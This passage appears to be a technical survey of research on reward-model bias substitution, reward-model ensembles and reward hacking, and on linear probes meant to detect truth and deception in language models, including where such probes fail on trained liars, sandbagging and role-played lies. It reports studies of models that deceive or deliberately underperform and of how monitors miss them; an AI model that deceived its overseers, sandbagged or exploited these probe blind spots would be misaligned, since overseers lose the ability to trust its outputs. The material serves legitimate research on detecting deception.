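Removing one shortcut can lead a language model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length, and repeated each setting with four random seeds:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
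| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to reward the confidence that remains.

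A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each standard deviation of extra length and 1 point for each standard deviation of extra confidence. A correction then removes the points for length and changes nothing else. If β is 1 and both features follow bell curves, training shifts the average of each feature by its own points plus the other feature's points times the correlation between them:

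| Correlation between length and confidence in the original language model's responses | Shift before the correction | Shift after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Length +2, confidence +1 | Length 0, confidence +1 |
| −0.5 | Length +1.5, confidence 0 | Length −0.5, confidence +1 |
| +0.5 | Length +2.5, confidence +2 | Length +0.5, confidence +1 |

In the second row, long responses tend to be less confident, so the rewards for length and confidence offset each other. When the correction removes the reward for length, the model becomes more confident, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. In the third row, the same correction makes the model less confident than it would otherwise have been.

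Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, but this does not reveal its full effect, which depends on the language model they later train. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test data are compatible with four outcomes. The correction may succeed, improve quality while shifting another bias, shift another bias without improving quality, or reduce quality without shifting any other bias. Testers cannot distinguish these outcomes with any score computed from the test data, even if they know the true quality of every response in it.

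They also prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes by training language models with and without the correction, then comparing the quality of their responses and any features that should not affect the score. They recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. Agreement can be related to length. Across eight language models, responses that sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although it did not significantly do so in the Llama experiment. Developers could still miss an increase in a bias they don't track.

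Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pooled set of responses. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before.

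### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes. The extended InfoRM study tested four ways of doing this. One averages the scores, another uses the lowest score, and a third subtracts points when the models disagree. The fourth, called WARM, averages the models' weights to produce a single reward model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons on helpfulness prompts that InfoRM won and lost against each alternative, so a strong alternative has few losses to InfoRM and many wins:

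| Alternative to InfoRM | Llama 2 (InfoRM won–lost) | Mistral (InfoRM won–lost) | Qwen 2.5 (InfoRM won–lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 58.5–13.9 | 75.5–8.6 | 71.1–13.4 |
| Average score | 49.2–15.3 | 40.3–20.2 | 34.8–22.0 |
| Lowest score | 44.0–17.7 | 55.5–16.0 | 46.2–17.6 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 48.7–15.6 | 49.7–19.6 | 44.9–19.6 |
| Averaged weights | 61.1–12.3 | 59.8–14.9 | 58.2–15.1 |

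Combining scores from several reward models consistently did better against InfoRM than using a single ordinary reward model, though the best way to combine them varied. Averaging the models' weights helped with Mistral and Qwen but not with Llama 2.

The benefit depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If five models each misjudge 10 percent of pairs independently, a majority vote is wrong on only about 0.9 percent, but if they all misjudge the same pairs, it is still wrong on 10 percent. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, state in the title of their 2024 study that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

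In the quiz, five reward models trained on the same 1,000 pairs could all learn the length rule. If they did, all five would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, so taking the lowest score or penalizing differences between scores would not reveal the mistake. Starting from different language models could make their errors less alike, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma learn different values from the same comparisons. But this would not correct mistakes that human checkers had made throughout the training data.

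## How simple probes for truth and deception generalize

A reward model can learn the length rule because it can compute almost anything about a response. Because linear probes can compute very little, researchers hoped they would find only properties that the monitored model already represents. Tests on truth and deception only partly support this hope. There is often a linear probe that works on many kinds of lie, but training on one kind usually produces a different probe.

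### A weighted sum of activations

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 3, −2) and b = 0.5, the score is −1.5. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability, here about 18 percent, and training looks for the weights that make the labels most probable. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction the activations lie.

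A weighted sum can't compute how the word "not" changes whether a sentence is true. Suppose a layer has one feature for whether a sentence's basic claim is correct and another for whether the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of these features is present, and no weighted sum of the two can separate those cases from the rest. A linear probe that judges both plain and negated sentences correctly must therefore be using a result that the model has already computed.

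*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern across layers. Probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly backward. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds of statement.

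Linear probes are complex by another measure, VC dimension. A layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations, so linear probes on that layer have a VC dimension of 8,193. Such a probe can fit almost any labels on 1,000 examples, even random ones.

### Measuring how much the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

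| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Weight decay could also raise selectivity, but dropout, a popular regularizer that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably do so. Researchers still compare probes with controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts the AUROC of control probes trained on altered labels.

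Voita and Titov instead compare description length, the number of bits needed to encode the probe and the labels together. On ELMo's first layer above the word representations, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5 percent accurate on real tags and 91.9 percent accurate on random ones. The real tags took 85,000 bits and the random ones 470,000, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy. On the word representations themselves, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 versus 93.7 percent), but the real tags still took fewer bits. Measuring description length with prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues also did, gave similar results.

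Both methods measure how easily a probe can read a property from the activations, but not whether it is the property the designers meant. In the quiz about capitals, a probe that detects the longer answer could have high selectivity and a very short code.

### Searching for truth without labels

If labels contain human mistakes, developers might do better without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". This removes most of the difference caused by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.

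The method then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. For each question, it minimizes

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes assigning both a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers reported whichever interpretation was more accurate.

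Averaged over five models and 10 datasets, the method was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy did not fall. Probes also transferred well between datasets. One trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8 percent on the other datasets, including those for unrelated tasks.

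Choosing the direction along which the paired texts differed most was enough to reach 70.1 percent accuracy. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature of a model's activations. If that held generally, a preference for the feature that is easiest to find would favor truth. However, they had not tested models that lie, and they noted that the method requires a model to be actively evaluating whether its input is true.

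### Prominent features that are not truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property f of a question, equal to 1 or 0, and let p_yes = f and p_no = 1 − f. The loss is then

(f − (1 − (1 − f)))² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

A probe that answered "yes" to every question about Peru and "no" to every other question would thus have a perfect loss. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute a given property or that training would find it. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, and nothing in the method ensures that this bias favors truth.

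The researchers tested contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They asked the model about movie reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of its probes learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some of them perfectly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels still worked, so the information about the reviews had not disappeared.

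In a subtler test, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Its examples showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. Two other methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer in this test.

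Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. In the test where the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. They still expect later methods to face a similar problem, because language models probably also represent people's beliefs, which can satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge. A human simulator's answers could satisfy these rules too.

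Removing distractions one at a time does not guarantee that a probe will find knowledge either. Contrast-consistent search already removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the answer word, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

### One truth direction or many

Labels can rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but probes trained with labels also give conflicting results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures when probes trained on one task are used to classify answers on another. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest answers and lies about geography perfectly separated honest answers from lies in science and history. But that study used only 12 facts per subject, and all the lies followed a similar template, so the probe may have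 learned the template.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one worked well on the other four. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

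A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. A general direction therefore existed, but narrow training had not found it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist in the same activations, and that a probe trained on one subject may mix them.

A small calculation shows why a preference for small weights can favor the wrong mixture. Suppose a feature g is +1 for true statements on every subject and −1 for false ones. A second feature, s, is +3 for true statements about geography and −3 for false ones, but the signs reverse in chemistry. To give true geography statements a score of 2, a probe needs weights with w_g + 3w_s = 2:

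| Weight on g | Weight on s | Sum of squared weights | Score for a true chemistry statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

Weight decay favors the second probe because s is larger and needs less weight to produce the same score. That probe gets every geography statement right and every chemistry statement wrong. If the training data also include chemistry, the same score of 2 requires w_g − 3w_s = 2, and only the first probe satisfies both conditions. The broader data change which probe is learned, even though the probe's form and the penalty stay the same.

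The general direction may also be less useful than its accuracy suggests. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along specialized truth directions, its confidence in correct answers rose, but pushing along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The model may therefore not use the general direction to decide what to say.

Post-training can move these directions apart. Probes trained on truth detected agreement-seeking lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who tested a probe before post-training could overestimate how well it would work afterward.

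### Probes that meet unfamiliar lies

Harder tests use lies that differ from the training examples in both subject and motive. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, where a model asserts something false, and tested them on four other sets of lies. They used two layers of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The averages for six kinds of probe ranged from 0.41 to 0.48 AUROC, slightly worse than guessing.

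These averages combine very different results. The standard linear probe did fairly well when the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, with an AUROC of 0.76 or 0.84 depending on the layer. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the AUROC was 0.14 or 0.13, so the probe usually ranked the honest responses as more deceptive. Reversing its scores would have made it a good detector of this kind of lie, but developers would need labeled examples of such lies to know to reverse them.

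For comparison, the researchers trained a separate probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. These probes averaged 0.93, but they used different activations from most of the others. After each response, the researchers asked the model whether it had been deceptive, filled in "No" as the answer, and recorded the activations there. The fairest comparison is with the one probe trained on fabrications that also used such a follow-up question. It averaged 0.41, so the different activations do not explain the gap.

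More flexible probes were also unreliable on unfamiliar lies. One that could multiply pairs of activations averaged 0.42, while the linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations, averaged 0.47. On a second model, Gemma 2 27B, the more flexible probe did better than the linear one (0.54 versus 0.49) when both were trained on a mixture of lies. Breaking the activations into a larger set of features that are mostly zero, which should make individual concepts easier to isolate, gave no overall gain.

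### What the training examples contrast

A common way to train a deception probe is to put the same factual statements after two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other telling it to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to identify which instruction came before a statement. Training leaves out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

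Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying how they were trained. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 percent, the set of facts 2.5 percent, and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent. All of these probes were linear, so their form cannot explain the differences in performance.

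The standard pair gave AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 across 10 test sets. Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it had learned something other than deception. For example, it flagged harmless fiction. In another test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in an aircraft before it crashed, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to departures from the assigned role, which in this case called for a lie.

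They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. Choosing the best of these probes for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The 0.797 is somewhat optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. A single probe that they chose in advance averaged 0.721. On new data made to show each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, so knowing which kind of deception to expect helps.

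### Breaking the link between truth and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified one of the shortcuts. Chat models usually obey instructions and usually tell the truth, so a probe can confuse the two. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B sums such as 7 + 6 and asked for the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the formatting instruction, as in "(13)", while the wrong one followed it, as in "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and most were close to 0.

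They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, then tested whether probes ranked true answers above the character's false ones. In the easier version, the true answers came from an ordinary assistant, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were true. In the harder version, both answers followed the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes:

| What the probe trained on | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
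|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, so telling the truth means disobeying. The perfect score in the last column is therefore expected. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 is more informative, because the training data included no flat-earthers or similar characters. On two Gemma models, this probe scored at least 0.900 in both tests with characters.

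This is the same remedy as adding short correct answers to the quiz about capitals. It worked without making the probe simpler, but someone had to suspect the shortcut first. Other shortcuts probably remain. On one Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known shortcuts, but only 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

### Choosing which directions a probe may use

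Developers can also restrict a probe to certain activation directions before training it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B had lied or been honest. They kept the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most, and looked for a smaller set that would transfer to other lies.

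In one approach, they added directions one at a time, keeping whichever most improved performance on labeled examples from the new setting. The labels guided only the choice of directions, and the weights still came from the role-playing data. In another, a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This approach needed no examples from the new setting, and it selected 19 directions. The table gives the AUROCs for two kinds of deception, a false report about insider trading and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test:

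| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, directions chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new setting, all 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that a probe trained on the original data using only 14 or 15 directions can transfer almost as well as one trained on the new setting. Ordinary training on the same data did not produce such a probe. A probe limited to the directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than one using the full set of activations.

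Using fewer directions was not enough by itself. A probe limited to the same number of directions, chosen because the activations varied most along them, did far worse on both kinds of deception. Both the successful and unsuccessful probes were simple, and choosing between them took either labels from the new setting or a judgment about what each direction meant. The language model's judgment closed 78 percent of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading but only 25 percent for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one source of training data, so it is unclear how widely the method would help.

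### Prompted lies and trained lies

Simple probes transfer well across many prompted lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on trivia questions with 64 prompts that gave models various reasons to lie. A linear probe can score well on this test after training only on simple facts paired with honest and dishonest instructions. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detection was better in more capable models. This is some of the best evidence that models represent their own lies in a form that a simple probe can read.

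The same probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. One of the trained models assumed that the user was a woman, used feminine grammar when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. It fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models for the probe trained on instruction pairs, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that read the model's answer to "Did you lie?"

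Part of the first probe's failure came from its threshold. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary responses, which did not suit the new models. A threshold error had also affected an influential 2025 study, which reported that a similar probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found the error in the study's code, and after they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2 percent.

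A language model that read the liars' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors this reader model because the researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, to be sure that the liars had not come to believe what they said. The results therefore do not show how well probes would detect lies that are not evident in the written reasoning, where developers would need a probe most.
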